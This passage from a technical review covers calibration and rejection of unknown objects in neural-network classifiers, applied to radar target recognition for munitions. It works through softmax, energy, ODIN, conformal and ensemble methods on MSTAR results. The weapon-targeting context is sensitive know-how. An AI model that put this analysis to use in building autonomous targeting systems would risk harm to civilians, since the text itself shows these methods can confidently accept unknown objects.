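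The last condition fails for ordinary images, whose pixel values lie between fixed limits, so the theorem does not apply to them directly. Raw radar echoes cover a much wider range of strengths than the pixels of a photograph, and how large the values in a radar input can get depends on how the designers rescale each image.

Hein and colleagues tested the effect on four standard image collections. They multiplied images of random noise by larger and larger factors until a network gave some class 99.9% confidence, which was always possible. The median factor ranged from 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits to 28 for one trained on house numbers. Most of the scaled inputs had pixel values outside the valid range, but when the researchers brought the values back within it, the normally trained networks still gave more than 95% confidence to at least 98.7% of the inputs.

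A network trained on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes of animals and vehicles, had an average confidence of 0.95 on new images of those classes and 0.80 on photographs of house numbers. The scores overlapped so much that a threshold accepting 95% of the images from known classes also accepted 78% of the house numbers. Noise adjusted to maximise confidence scored higher than nearly all the real images.

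Hein and colleagues also analysed radial basis function networks, in which each logit is a weighted sum of terms that shrink as the input moves away from stored training examples. Far from all the examples, every logit is close to zero, so softmax gives each of ten classes a probability of about 0.1. The high confidence in the theorem therefore comes from the differences between a ReLU network's logits, which can keep growing with distance, rather than from softmax alone.

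### What the probability means

Networks can also be overconfident about objects in their library. If a network gives 95% confidence to a large group of known vehicles but names only 85% of them correctly, its confidence is ten percentage points too high. Engineers can measure this error with labelled images of known vehicles, then lower the stated confidence to match the measured accuracy. For an unknown vehicle there is no such accuracy to match, because every class the network can name is wrong.

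A network can therefore be perfectly calibrated on known vehicles and still mislead its operators. Suppose it gives 99% confidence to 1,000 known vehicles and names 990 correctly. If it then gives 99% confidence to 100 unknown vehicles, its accuracy at that confidence falls to 90% (990 of 1,100) because the mix of objects has changed, not the network.

A softmax probability is best read as conditional on the object being in the library. Vaze and colleagues write it as *p*(*y* | *x*, *y* ∈ *C*), the probability of class *y* given the image *x* and given that *y* belongs to the set of known classes *C*. To find the probability that an object is a T-72, an operator would need

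P(T-72 | image) = P(T-72 | image, in library) × P(in library | image).

Softmax estimates the probability that an object is a T-72, assuming that it belongs to a class in the library. The actual probability of a T-72 is that estimate multiplied by the probability that an object with that appearance is in the library. If the softmax estimate is 0.99 but only one in five such objects is in the library, the probability of a T-72 is about 0.2. The second probability depends on what else is in the area and how much it looks like the known vehicles, and training images of known vehicles contain no information about either.

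A network's confidence may also be low only because a known object is hard to classify. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) measured how much this harms rejection in 56 ImageNet networks. The highest softmax probability separated unknown images from correctly classified known ones with an AUROC of about 0.91, but from misclassified known ones with an AUROC of only 0.68. A weapon that used this score to reject unknown objects would therefore also reject some real targets.

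### Whether a better classifier rejects better

In 2021, Vaze and colleagues argued that these weaknesses mattered less than many researchers thought, because a more accurate closed-set classifier is also better at rejecting unknown classes. They found a correlation of 0.95 between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for three methods on standard collections of small images. The correlation may overstate the benefit of improving a particular classifier, because it compares results across collections, and some collections are probably easier for both tasks.

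A test on a single dataset is better evidence. Vaze and colleagues used 20 known and 180 unknown classes, and trained the same small network for longer, with more varied images and other standard improvements. Accuracy rose from 64.3% to 84.2% and AUROC from 0.696 to 0.830. On ImageNet, across many network designs, the correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.88 for unknown classes similar to the known ones and 0.63 for less similar ones.

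They offered two explanations. The first is that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so low confidence becomes a more reliable warning. This argument is incomplete because calibration concerns known classes, so it has to assume that unknown objects will receive low confidence too. The second is based on measurements showing that training lengthened the feature vectors of known objects much more than those of unknown ones, which left the unknown objects with smaller logits. This does not contradict the theorem of Hein and colleagues, because the theorem concerns inputs far beyond the training data and these unknown objects were ordinary photographs.

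Even a strong classifier made many errors. On photographs of aircraft, with 50 types known, thresholding the highest logit gave an AUROC of 0.91 for the unknown types least like the known ones and 0.82 for the others. Vaze and colleagues also noted that the correlation seemed less clear when accuracy was already very high.

Later work limits the claim further. Krumpl and colleagues kept the network design and training images the same, varied only the training method, and averaged the results of 21 rejection methods. Rejection tended to improve with accuracy up to that of the standard network, 76.19%, with a correlation of 0.38. Above that level, the correlation was −0.08, which is weak evidence that higher accuracy harms rejection but gives no reason to expect further gains to improve it. Some training methods that raise accuracy also narrow the range of the highest logits, which makes known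 and unknown images overlap more. This hurt some rejection methods much more than others.

In *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) reported that radar methods with better closed-set performance also did better once unknown vehicles appeared, the same positive correlation that Vaze and colleagues reported. They trained on seven MSTAR vehicles and withheld the T-72, BMP-2 and BTR-70, then repeated the comparison with as few as three known vehicles. They based their conclusion on performance curves for four methods, without reporting a correlation coefficient, and the methods differ in more than their closed-set accuracy. Some infrared results, covered with the yes-or-no checks for each class, go against the correlation. Even if it holds for radar, accuracy on the standard MSTAR test is already near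 99%, so there is little left to gain by raising it.

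## Making stated confidence match accuracy

Calibration methods adjust a network's stated confidence to match its accuracy. They help an operator predict errors on known vehicles, but they help much less with unknown ones.

### Measuring the mismatch

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define perfect calibration as

P(*Ŷ* = *Y* | *P̂* = *p*) = *p*, for every *p* from 0 to 1,

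where *Y* is the true class, *Ŷ* is the network's answer and *P̂* is its confidence. Of all the answers with a confidence of 0.8, for example, 80% should be right. No finite test can check this exactly, because confidence varies continuously and few answers share exactly the same value. Engineers therefore sort the answers into bins, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of right answers. A reliability diagram plots accuracy against confidence. The points for a calibrated network lie on the diagonal, and those for an overconfident one fall below it.

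The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the diagram to a single number. It averages the gaps between accuracy and confidence, weighting each bin by its share of the answers:

ECE = Σ (*nₘ* / *n*) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here *nₘ* is the number of answers in bin *m*, and *n* is the total. The table works through an example with 100 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Right | Accuracy | Gap | Gap × share of answers |
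|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 48 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| 0.70 | 40 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The ECE is 0.09, so the stated confidence differs from the accuracy by nine percentage points on average. All of that error comes from the more confident answers, which an operator is most likely to act on. For this reason, some researchers also report the maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, which is 0.15 here.

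A low ECE doesn't make the confidence useful. If the network had given all 100 answers a confidence of 0.76, its ECE would be zero, because 76 of them are right, but these identical scores would not help anyone find the 24 wrong ones.

The choice of bins also affects the result. A very accurate network puts nearly all its answers in the top bin, so the other bins may hold only a few images each. Adaptive ECE sets the bin edges so that every bin holds the same number of answers. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) describes it as more resilient than the standard version.

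### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that networks had become less well calibrated as they became more accurate. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a five-layer network of an older design had an ECE of 4.85%, compared with 16.53% for a modern 110-layer network. In their experiments, deeper and wider networks and weaker weight decay were associated with worse calibration. Late in the training of one network, its error rate on test images fell from 29% to 27%, but its probabilities for the same images became less accurate, as measured by cross-entropy loss.

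Their remedy, temperature scaling, divides every logit by the same positive number *T* before softmax:

*pₖ* = e^(*zₖ*/*T*) / [e^(*z₁*/*T*) + … + e^(*z_K*/*T*)]

A temperature *T* above 1 shrinks the gaps between logits and lowers the confidence, and a temperature below 1 does the opposite. Engineers leave the trained network unchanged and choose the *T* that gives the lowest cross-entropy loss on a validation set of labelled images kept out of training. The largest logit remains the largest, so the network gives the same answers.

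On the 110-layer network, temperature scaling cut the ECE from 16.53% to 1.26%. Guo and colleagues also tried matrix scaling, which fits about 10,000 parameters for 100 classes, while temperature scaling fits only one. It overfitted the small validation set and raised the ECE to 25.49%. Temperature scaling remains a standard technique, according to *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*.

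The next table applies a temperature of 3, chosen only for illustration, to the three objects from the softmax example.

| Object | Logits divided by 3 | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle, clear image | 3.00, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.999 | 0.857 |
| Unknown vehicle | 1.33, −0.33, −0.67 | 0.991 | 0.755 |
| Known vehicle that resembles another | 3.00, 1.67, 0.33 | 0.982 | 0.750 |

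The network still assigns the unknown vehicle to the first class, and still gives it slightly higher confidence than the third object, a real target. None of the three objects now reaches 0.98, so an operator who had used that threshold would have to lower it, but the new threshold would not separate the objects any better.

At a temperature of 4, the order of those two objects would reverse, with 0.665 for the target and 0.662 for the unknown vehicle. That margin is too small to use, but the reversal shows that temperature can affect rejection. Some methods choose a temperature to improve rejection, and it may not be the one that gives the best calibration.

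### When the validation set no longer applies

Guo and colleagues assume that the training, validation and test images come from the same distribution. An unknown vehicle violates this assumption. No known class is correct for it, so the only calibrated confidence would be zero. But with *K* classes, the highest softmax probability can't fall below 1/*K* (0.1 for a library of ten vehicles) at any temperature. Raising the temperature enough to approach that minimum would also make the network's confidence on known vehicles far too low. Engineers could fit the temperature to a mixture of known and unknown vehicles, but the resulting confidence would be calibrated only where the same mixture occurred.

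The assumption also fails if known vehicles appear under new conditions. The network may make more errors, but the temperature still reflects its accuracy on the validation set.

Lee and Kim (2025), in *Semantic-Aware Gaussian Process Calibration with Structured Layerwise Kernels for Deep Neural Networks*, tested calibration on the ten MSTAR vehicles after a change of viewing angle. They report training three networks on 3,671 images taken at a depression angle of 15° and testing them on 3,502 images taken at 17° and 30°. However, the standard split has 3,671 training images at 17°, so they may have swapped 15° and 17°.

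They compared temperature scaling with a correction based on a Gaussian process, a statistical method that predicts a value for a new example from the values of similar examples. The method also gives a margin of error, which is wider when there are few similar examples. Here, the Gaussian process predicts the error in the network's confidence. If the confidence is 0.95, the error is +0.05 for a right answer and −0.95 for a wrong one. The correction adds the predicted error to the stated confidence, which lowers the confidence if the network was often wrong about similar images.

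The simpler version of the method measures similarity using the stated confidence and the features from one layer of the network. Lee and Kim recommend the version that combines the features from all the layers. The table gives the ECE for each network, with a range for the all-layer version because they tried two ways of condensing the features.

| Network | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Uncorrected ECE | Temperature scaling | Best single layer | All layers |
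|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional | 100% | 97.9% | 0.011 | 0.021 | 0.008 | 0.008–0.014 |
| All-convolutional | 98.6% | 76.4% | 0.183 | 0.169 | 0.088 | 0.085–0.122 |
| ResNet-18 | 99.3% | 92.8% | 0.034 | 0.034 | 0.020 | 0.030–0.032 |

A validation set may reveal little about a network's accuracy on test images. The all-convolutional network's accuracy was 98.6% on the validation images and 76.4% on the test images, so the temperature fitted to the validation images (1.23) corrected only a small part of its overconfidence. The change of angle was probably not the only cause of the drop in accuracy. Test accuracy had been 93.3% one pass through the training data earlier, which suggests that training was unstable. Engineers would not have noticed the drop without test labels.

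For the small convolutional network, temperature scaling doubled the ECE. Because the network had classified every validation image correctly, lowering the temperature kept reducing the loss, and the fitted value was 0.03. Dividing the logits by this temperature makes the gaps between them about 32 times larger. Two nearly tied classes, with logits only 0.1 apart, would then have probabilities of 0.96 and 0.04. Accuracy near 99% is common on MSTAR, so other researchers could easily run into the same problem.

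The Gaussian process did better, but the "best single layer" column overstates its practical value. Lee and Kim point out that the best layer differs between networks and that nobody can identify it without the test labels. Combining all the layers avoids that choice, but it raised the maximum calibration error of ResNet-18 from 0.31 to more than 0.9 because it gave low confidence to some correct answers. But the maximum can depend on very few images. For example, the uncorrected small network had a gap of 0.66 in one bin, but its ECE of 0.011 means the bin held at most 1.6% of the test images.

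The MSTAR tests included no unknown vehicles, but Lee and Kim's other test, on simulated astronomical observations, included classes missing from the training data. Accuracy was 70.6% on the training set and 30.4% on the test set. The ECE was 0.268 without correction, 0.225 with temperature scaling and 0.154 with the best Gaussian process. Unknown classes explain only part of the remaining error, because the test set also had fainter objects and a different balance of classes.

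### Ensembles, Bayesian and evidential networks

Temperature scaling uses only the logits of a single network. An ensemble combines several networks trained separately from different random starting weights. Suppose three networks classify an unknown vehicle, and two of them assign probabilities of 0.99 and 0.98 to the T-72. The third classifies it as a BMP-2 and assigns only 0.02 to the T-72. The average probability for the T-72 is 0.66, so the disagreement lowers the confidence. If all three had made the same mistake, the average would have stayed high.

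A radar experiment suggests that shared mistakes limit the benefit of combining networks. In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) trained 25 networks of the same design to recognise ten vehicles from the SAMPLE dataset. Most of the training images were simulated, and they varied how many measured images they added. They also trained the networks to produce short feature vectors for three other vehicle types, a form of outlier exposure. The rejection score was the length of the feature vector, averaged over the networks. They tested the networks on measured images, including some of vehicle types absent from training.

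| Measured training images | Networks | AUROC | Accuracy on the ten known vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.823 | 43.2% |
| 0 | 25 | 0.797 | 35.2% |
| 250 | 1 | 0.912 | 86.2% |
| 250 | 25 | 0.952 | 92.2% |

The ensemble improved both figures with 250 measured images but made both worse with none, although the paper's text says that AUROC improved in every case. The networks had all learned from the same simulated images, so they probably shared many errors, which averaging cannot remove.

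Once Flynn and colleagues applied a threshold, the best ensemble in the table correctly named or rejected only 74.0% of all test images. They attribute much of the loss to unknown vehicles that the networks assigned to two of the known classes. They did not measure calibration, so the experiment supports using ensembles to aid rejection but does not show that the ensembles' stated confidence is accurate.

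A Bayesian neural network applies a similar idea within one model. Training produces a probability distribution over the possible values of each weight instead of a single value. The system draws many sets of weights from these distributions, runs the image through the network with each set and averages the results. The predictions should vary more where the training data leave the weights uncertain. This takes much more computation, and Lee and Kim note that such networks can be less accurate than ordinary ones.

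Evidential methods need only one network and one forward pass. The network outputs a non-negative amount of evidence *eₖ* for each of the *K* classes. These amounts define a Dirichlet distribution over possible sets of class probabilities. With *S* = *K* + Σ*eₖ*, the probability of class *k* is (*eₖ* + 1)/*S* and the uncertainty is *K*/*S*.

For three classes, evidence of (30, 30, 0) gives the first two classes a probability of 0.49 each and an uncertainty of 0.05, because the image strongly resembles two known vehicles. Evidence of (0, 0, 0) gives every class a probability of 0.33 and an uncertainty of 1. The method can therefore represent the difference between an ambiguous vehicle and an unfamiliar one. But the network learns to produce evidence from known vehicles. Unless training also includes other objects, nothing forces the network to produce little evidence when shown an unknown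 vehicle that shares features with the known ones.

Evidential learning has attracted radar researchers because it needs little computation. *Cross-Resolution SAR Target Detection Using Structural Hierarchy Adaptation and Reliable Adjacency Alignment* (2025) applies it to detecting targets when the radar's resolution changes. *ELC* (2026) compares an evidential classifier with a Bayesian one on two synthetic sets of radar pulses and three sets of recordings from radio transmitters. Both classifiers can withhold a classification when their uncertainty is high. At a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 decibels, where the noise has 100 times the power of the signal, withholding uncertain classifications improved the evidential classifier's recall on synthetic pulses by up to 46%. This is useful evidence about noisy signals, but not about recognizing unknown radars, because a pulse from a known radar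 still belongs to a known class when it is noisy.

### Conformal prediction sets

Conformal prediction replaces a single name with a set of possible names, such as {T-72, T-62}, and guarantees how often the set will contain the correct name. Vladimir Vovk and collaborators pioneered it in the 1990s, according to *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (2026). The method works with the scores of almost any classifier.

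In the most practical version, engineers choose an acceptable error rate α and set aside *n* labelled images, called the calibration set, that the network has not trained on. They give each image a nonconformity score, which is high if the image looks unlike its true class. A simple choice is one minus the softmax probability of that class. For a new image, the system calculates the score that each candidate class *y* would have and compares it with the calibration scores:

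*p*(*y*) = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (*n* + 1)

The prediction set contains every class for which *p*(*y*) is greater than α.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, a class enters the prediction set if its score is no higher than the tenth-highest calibration score. If that calibration score is 0.60, the class needs a softmax probability of at least 0.40.

| Object | Softmax probabilities for A, B and C | Prediction set |
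|---|---|---|
| Vehicle A, clear image | 0.999, 0.001, 0.000 | {A} |
| Vehicle A, poor image | 0.50, 0.45, 0.05 | {A, B} |
| Unknown vehicle | 0.991, 0.007, 0.002 | {A} |

The guarantee follows from a counting argument. If the new image is a known vehicle taken under the same conditions as the calibration images, the score of its true class is equally likely to hold any of the 100 places in the ranking. The set omits the true class only if that score is among the ten highest, which has a probability of 10%. The set therefore contains the true class 90% of the time, however poor the network is, although a poor network produces larger sets.

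The argument requires exchangeability, which means that shuffling the calibration images and the new image would not change the probability of the data. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (2024) calls this the method's only assumption. It is weaker than assuming that the images are independent, but images taken over a test range in summer are unlikely to be exchangeable with images of the same vehicles in snow. The guarantee is an average over all images. With ten equally common vehicles, the sets could contain the true class 93% of the time for nine of them and only 63% for the tenth, and still reach 90% overall.

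An unknown vehicle weakens the guarantee further, because a set of known classes can never contain its true class. *Conformal Inference for Open-Set and Imbalanced Classification* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) shows that if ν is the probability that the next object belongs to a class missing from the data, the share of sets that contain the true class is at least 1 − α − ν and at most 1 − ν. With α = 0.1 and ν = 0.3, the promised 90% falls to between 60% and 70%. The method still guarantees that at most 10% of all objects will be known vehicles whose true class is missing from the set.

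Xie and colleagues restore the full guarantee by adding a "joker" label that stands for every class not yet seen to the possible answers. They decide when to include it using a statistical test related to the Good–Turing estimator, which biologists can use to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a new species. The estimator divides the number of species caught exactly once by the total number of animals caught, because many single catches suggest that more species remain to be found.

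This reasoning suits a random sample of whatever is present, but people choose which vehicles go into a target library and usually collect many images of each. No MSTAR vehicle appears only once, so the estimated chance of a new type would be zero. The guarantee with the joker still requires the known and unknown vehicles to come from the same exchangeable stream, and a deliberately chosen library does not meet that requirement.

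Another approach lets the set be empty. *Effects of label noise on the classification of outlier observations* (2025) explains that if an object conforms poorly to every known class, no class enters the set and the algorithm abstains. In *Prediction and outlier detection in classification problems*, Guan and Tibshirani (2019) designed BCOPS for cases where the training and test data differ. The method is meant to include the right class as often as possible for known objects and to return an empty set for outliers.

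Whether an unknown vehicle gets an empty set depends on the score. In the table above, the unknown vehicle gets the set {A} because its softmax probability for A is high. If the score were the logit instead, with a minimum of 6 for a class to enter the set, the clear image of vehicle A would still get {A} because its highest logit is 9, but the unknown vehicle would get an empty set because its highest logit is 4. The coverage guarantee for known vehicles is the same with either score, and it does not limit how often an unknown vehicle is given a name.

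### Calibration in open-set target recognition

Researchers have published only a handful of studies on calibrating target-recognition networks, far fewer than on rejecting unknown vehicles. Apart from Lee and Kim's work, the main examples come from two groups. Chakravarthy, Ashby and Zelnio presented *Predicting calibrated confidence intervals for open set SAR target classification* at a conference in 2023 and published a follow-up paper, *Calibrated confidences and prediction sets for open set SAR ATR*, in 2024.

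The 2024 paper calibrates radar classifiers on both closed-set and open-set problems, using only a small amount of measured data for training and calibration. Chakravarthy and colleagues then use the calibrated confidences to build prediction sets that include the true target, with an error rate the user chooses. Flynn and colleagues describe the underlying method as adversarial reciprocal points learning, which trains a network to reduce its risk of misclassifying unknown objects. The 2024 paper's abstract gives no expected calibration error, coverage or set size, so it does not show how well the calibration worked.

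In any design of this kind, the promised error rate can cover only known vehicles if the sets can contain only known classes. Having few measured images also makes the sets less informative. With an error rate of 5% and fewer than 19 calibration images, *p*(*y*) is always above 0.05, so every set lists every class in the library. A separate guarantee for each of ten vehicles would need at least 19 measured images of each, or 190 in total. Simulated images would be easier to obtain, but they are not exchangeable with measured ones.

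*Unified Calibration-Based Failure Prediction Quantization for Automatic Target Recognition* (2025) presents a method meant to predict both the misnaming of known targets and the acceptance of unknown ones. During training, the method exposes the network to examples outside the known classes by generating artificial classes with soft labels, which divide the probability among several classes. In use, it measures how similar and dissimilar a new object is to the known classes and produces an "identifiability" score to guide the decision. According to the abstract, the method outperformed others on two popular datasets in both open-set recognition and reliability assessment, but the abstract does not give the size of the improvement.

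A score can rank reliable answers above unreliable ones, and improve on other methods, without being calibrated. An operator would need a reliability diagram for the identifiability score before treating a value of 0.9 as a 90% chance of being right. The test used to draw the diagram would need to include unknown vehicles in roughly the proportion expected in the field.

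## Rejecting on the network's own scores

The easiest way to make a closed-set network reject unknown objects is to leave the trained network unchanged and add a rule that computes a rejection score from its outputs. Researchers call such rules post-hoc methods. Engineers could add one to a classifier already in service without retraining it, but they would still have to choose a threshold for the score.

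### Softmax, logit and energy scores

Three of the best-known rules need only the logits *z₁* to *z_K*:

- Maximum softmax probability: *s* = max *pₖ*, the network's ordinary confidence
- Maximum logit: *s* = max *zₖ*
- Energy: *s* = ln[e^(*z₁*) + e^(*z₂*) + … + e^(*z_K*)]

Strictly, the energy is the negative of the last expression, but researchers usually flip the sign so that a higher score means a more familiar object, as it does for the other two scores. The table shows all three rules applied to the invented vehicles from the softmax example.

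| Object | Logits | Maximum softmax | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known vehicle, clear image | 9, 2, 1 | 0.999 | 9 | 9.001 |
| Unknown vehicle | 4, −1, −2 | 0.991 | 4 | 4.009 |
| Known vehicle that resembles another | 9, 5, 1 | 0.982 | 9 | 9.018 |

The first two vehicles have nearly the same softmax score, while their logits and energy scores differ by about 5. Softmax ranks the third vehicle below the unknown one, so no softmax threshold can accept both real targets and reject the unknown vehicle. Any logit or energy threshold between about 4.1 and 9 does both. The wider gap is not an advantage in itself, because a threshold depends only on the order of the scores.

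*Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (2020) gives a similar pair from a real network trained on CIFAR-10. A photograph from a known class had a softmax score of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, and a photograph of a house number had 0.99 and 7.11. Both scores put the two images in the same order, so this pair alone doesn't favour either, but the paper also reports better detection with energy across its experiments. It explains the difference with an identity:

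ln(maximum softmax) = maximum logit − energy score.

For the third vehicle, 9 − 9.018 is −0.018, the logarithm of 0.982. The subtraction cancels the overall size of the logits.

Energy and maximum logit are usually close when one logit is far above the rest, but they differ when several are high. Logits of (5, 5, 5) give an energy score of 6.10, and logits of (6, 0, 0) give 6.00, so energy ranks the first object higher even though the network gives all three classes equal probability. Maximum logit ranks the second object higher.

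Neither rule is guaranteed to reject unknown objects. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the gaps between logits, so training does not directly require unfamiliar objects to have small logits. Vaze and colleagues found, by measuring feature vectors, that trained networks often do give them small logits, but there will be exceptions. *CORE* (2026) notes that these scores miss any unknown object that produces confident logits, and that unknowns resembling a known class are the most likely to do so.

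### ODIN

ODIN, the "out-of-distribution detector for neural networks", keeps the softmax score but changes two steps in its calculation. First, it divides the logits by a temperature *T*, which can be much higher than calibration would require. At a high temperature, the score is approximately

(1/*K*) × [1 + (*z*ₘₐₓ − *z̄*)/*T*],

where *z̄* is the average logit. The ranking then depends on how far the highest logit stands above the average. That distance is 5 for the clear known vehicle, 4 for the known vehicle that resembles another and 3.67 for the unknown one, which now has the lowest score of the three. This is the same reversal that appeared, by a tiny margin, at a temperature of 4.

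The second step alters the image slightly. *Efficacy of Pixel-Level OOD Detection for Semantic Segmentation* (2019) writes it out for images whose pixels the network labels one by one. For a single whole-image score, it becomes

*x̃* = *x* − ε × sign(−∇ₓ ln *S*(*x*; *T*)).

Here *S* is the highest softmax probability at temperature *T*, and the gradient ∇ₓ gives the effect of each pixel on log *S*. The system changes every pixel by a small amount ε in whichever direction raises *S*, then runs the network again on the altered image. The ODIN paper reports that this change affects known images more than unknown ones, which moves their scores further apart. The method requires extra computation for every object.

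A weapon designer would have more trouble with the tuning. According to *Out of Distribution Detection on ImageNet-O* (2022), engineers need to adjust *T* and ε for each combination of known and unknown data, and the designer lacks the unknown data. *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (2025), a review, describes a successor called Generalized ODIN that sets ε using known data alone, but it also changes the training objective, so engineers cannot simply add it to a trained network.

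### When known and unknown vehicles trade places

Lee and Kim (2024), in *Adaptive Residual Transformation for Enhanced Feature-Based OOD Detection in SAR Imagery*, ran a withheld-class test on MSTAR twice, swapping the known and unknown groups the second time. The first network learned the 2S1 gun and four light armoured vehicles (the BMP-2, BRDM-2, BTR-60 and BTR-70). The unknowns were the D7 bulldozer, the T-62 and T-72 tanks, the ZIL-131 truck and the ZSU-23-4 anti-aircraft gun. The maximum softmax probability separated the two groups well on 3,502 test images.

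When the second group became the known one, the scores largely failed to separate known vehicles from unknown ones, although the best threshold hardly changed. Lee and Kim had chosen that threshold after seeing every test score, including those of the unknown vehicles, so a different threshold would not have solved the problem. They show the scores only as scatter plots and report no AUROC or error rate for softmax, so the size of the drop is uncertain.

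They do not explain why the result depends on the direction. A network that must distinguish four similar armoured vehicles may learn fine details that also set a tank or a bulldozer apart. A network may be able to separate a bulldozer, a truck and a tank using coarser features that a BTR-60 might share. This can be only part of the explanation, because the second group also contains two similar tanks. A researcher who had tried only the first split would have reported that softmax rejection works on radar images.

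### Lee and Kim's residual method

Lee and Kim then looked for a steadier score in the features of the second-to-last layer. They trained the network with label smoothing, which discourages overconfidence by replacing targets of 1 and 0 with less extreme values. With five classes, the target probability was 0.68 for the right class and 0.08 for each of the others.

After training, the method takes the feature vector of every correctly classified training image and rescales it to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. It does the same for a new image and subtracts a training vector from the result. The difference, called a residual, has a variance of

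σ² = 2(1 − ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between the two vectors. A correlation of 0.9 gives a variance of 0.2, and a correlation of 0.1 gives 1.8. A vehicle should therefore leave small residuals against images of its own class and larger ones against other classes. In one example, a new image of the 2S1 gun left a variance below 1 only against the 2S1 training images. The system rejects a vehicle if its residuals exceed the limit for every known class, and each limit is the largest value found in that class's training data.

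Because the variance depends only on ρ, the simplest version of this method should perform much like a comparison of correlations, and it did in the tests. Residuals made more difference as inputs to four existing scores, most of which measure distance from the known classes. The table gives each score's AUROC before and after residuals replaced its original inputs, using a quarter of the usual training images. Ranges cover variants of the same method.

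| Score | First group known: features | First group known: residuals | Second group known: features | Second group known: residuals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation and variance | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.62–0.66 |
| OpenMax | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.45 | 0.63 |
| ViM | 0.75 | 0.77–0.81 | 0.51–0.52 | 0.31 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 0.59–0.60 |

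After the swap, no version scored above 0.66. Some fell below 0.5, which means unknown vehicles tended to look more familiar than known ones. The small training set cannot explain the drop, because both directions used about 450 images.

Lee and Kim present residuals as a way to keep performance stable when the unknown vehicles change, and their results support this for some scores. Across five choices of known and unknown vehicles, residuals raised the AUROC of OpenMax every time and of Mahalanobis distance four times, in one case from 0.46 to 0.87. They lowered the AUROC of the nearest-neighbour score every time.

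Their best result came from the first group with the full training set, where residuals raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance from 0.93 to 0.97. A threshold chosen afterwards to keep 95% of known vehicles would have accepted 12% of unknown ones. With limits fixed in advance from the training images, the system kept 99% of known vehicles but accepted 83% of unknown ones. The score separated known from unknown vehicles well, but the preset limits were much too loose. The 12% and 83% figures come from slightly different ways of combining the classes, but the gap is far too large for that to be the main reason.

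Radar researchers have also tried post-processing on YOLO, a detector that finds and classifies objects in one pass over an image. As with a classifier, post-processing avoids the need to develop a new network or train with an added background class. Rejection is harder to measure in a detector because it is trained to ignore everything except its known classes. It may not draw a box around an unknown vehicle, and the rejection rule then has nothing to score. A test that counts only boxed objects would omit such vehicles, even though ignoring them is a safe outcome for a weapon.

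### Doubt about the class and novelty

Li and colleagues argue that failures like the swapped-class result occur because a softmax score measures doubt about which known class is correct, not whether the input is novel. In their view, no adjustment to the scoring rule will fix this.

Their first kind of evidence comes from ImageNet photographs that contain objects from several known classes. More than one label is correct for these photographs, so the network divides its confidence among them. Logit-based scores separated these photographs from images of unknown classes with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

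The opposite case, in which a network accepts an unknown object, matters more for a weapon. Photographs of striped textures, which belong to no ImageNet class, received about the same confidence as known objects. Li and colleagues also tested 14 networks with thresholds set to accept 95% of known images. Using softmax, maximum logit, energy or entropy (a measure of how evenly the probabilities are spread), the networks accepted more than 60% of unknown images on average.

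They report an even higher rate for a language model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. The model was right 96.3% of the time on its own data, but based on its scores it also accepted more than 90% of the examples from two other collections. This evidence is weaker than it appears because one of those collections, SNLI, poses the same task with the same three possible answers. SNLI is therefore a covariate shift, and accepting its examples may be the right decision.

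The argument applies most directly to softmax. In the worked example, the network's output shows almost no uncertainty about the unknown vehicle, yet a logit threshold rejects it, so logit size must carry some information besides uncertainty. This objection is fair in principle, but the 60% figure includes both maximum logit and energy, and neither can help when the features overlap, as they did for the dogs and cats.

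Li and colleagues considered several other approaches, including combining logits with feature distances in the hope that each would detect inputs the other missed. They added a softmax score to a Mahalanobis score. The sum helped some networks reject textures but had no clear advantage on two other datasets.

Another proposed remedy is to use Bayesian neural networks or ensembles, which estimate uncertainty about the network's weights. That uncertainty shrinks as the network trains on more images of known classes, even though the number of unknown objects in the world stays the same. Li and colleagues trained a Bayesian last layer to recognise aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, it became worse at detecting other objects, until its performance was close to that of an ordinary network.

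Larger networks trained on more varied images improve rejection, and Li and colleagues recommend such training to anyone who uses these scores. But the gains came slowly. A linear classifier trained on both the known and the unknown images still had an error of over 5%, even with features from a very large network trained on internet-scale data.

Replacing the classifier with a model of the known data, and rejecting inputs to which the model assigns low probability, can fail even when the model is accurate. Li and colleagues give a one-dimensional example. Suppose known objects have values centred on 0 and unknown objects have values centred on 2, with the same spread. An accurate model of the known objects gives −2 and 2 the same low probability, although a value of −2 almost certainly comes from a known object. The best rule would reject only high values, but finding it requires knowing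 where the unknown objects lie.

Another defence accepts the distinction between doubtful known objects and new ones but questions how much it matters. A user who wants to avoid wrong answers has reason to reject both. Some researchers therefore study them together as failure detection, as Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) do in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. For a munition, holding fire on an ambiguous tank means missing a target, which is usually less serious than hitting a bus. This defence justifies rejecting doubtful objects, but rejecting on the network's scores would not catch a bus that it confidently calls a tank.

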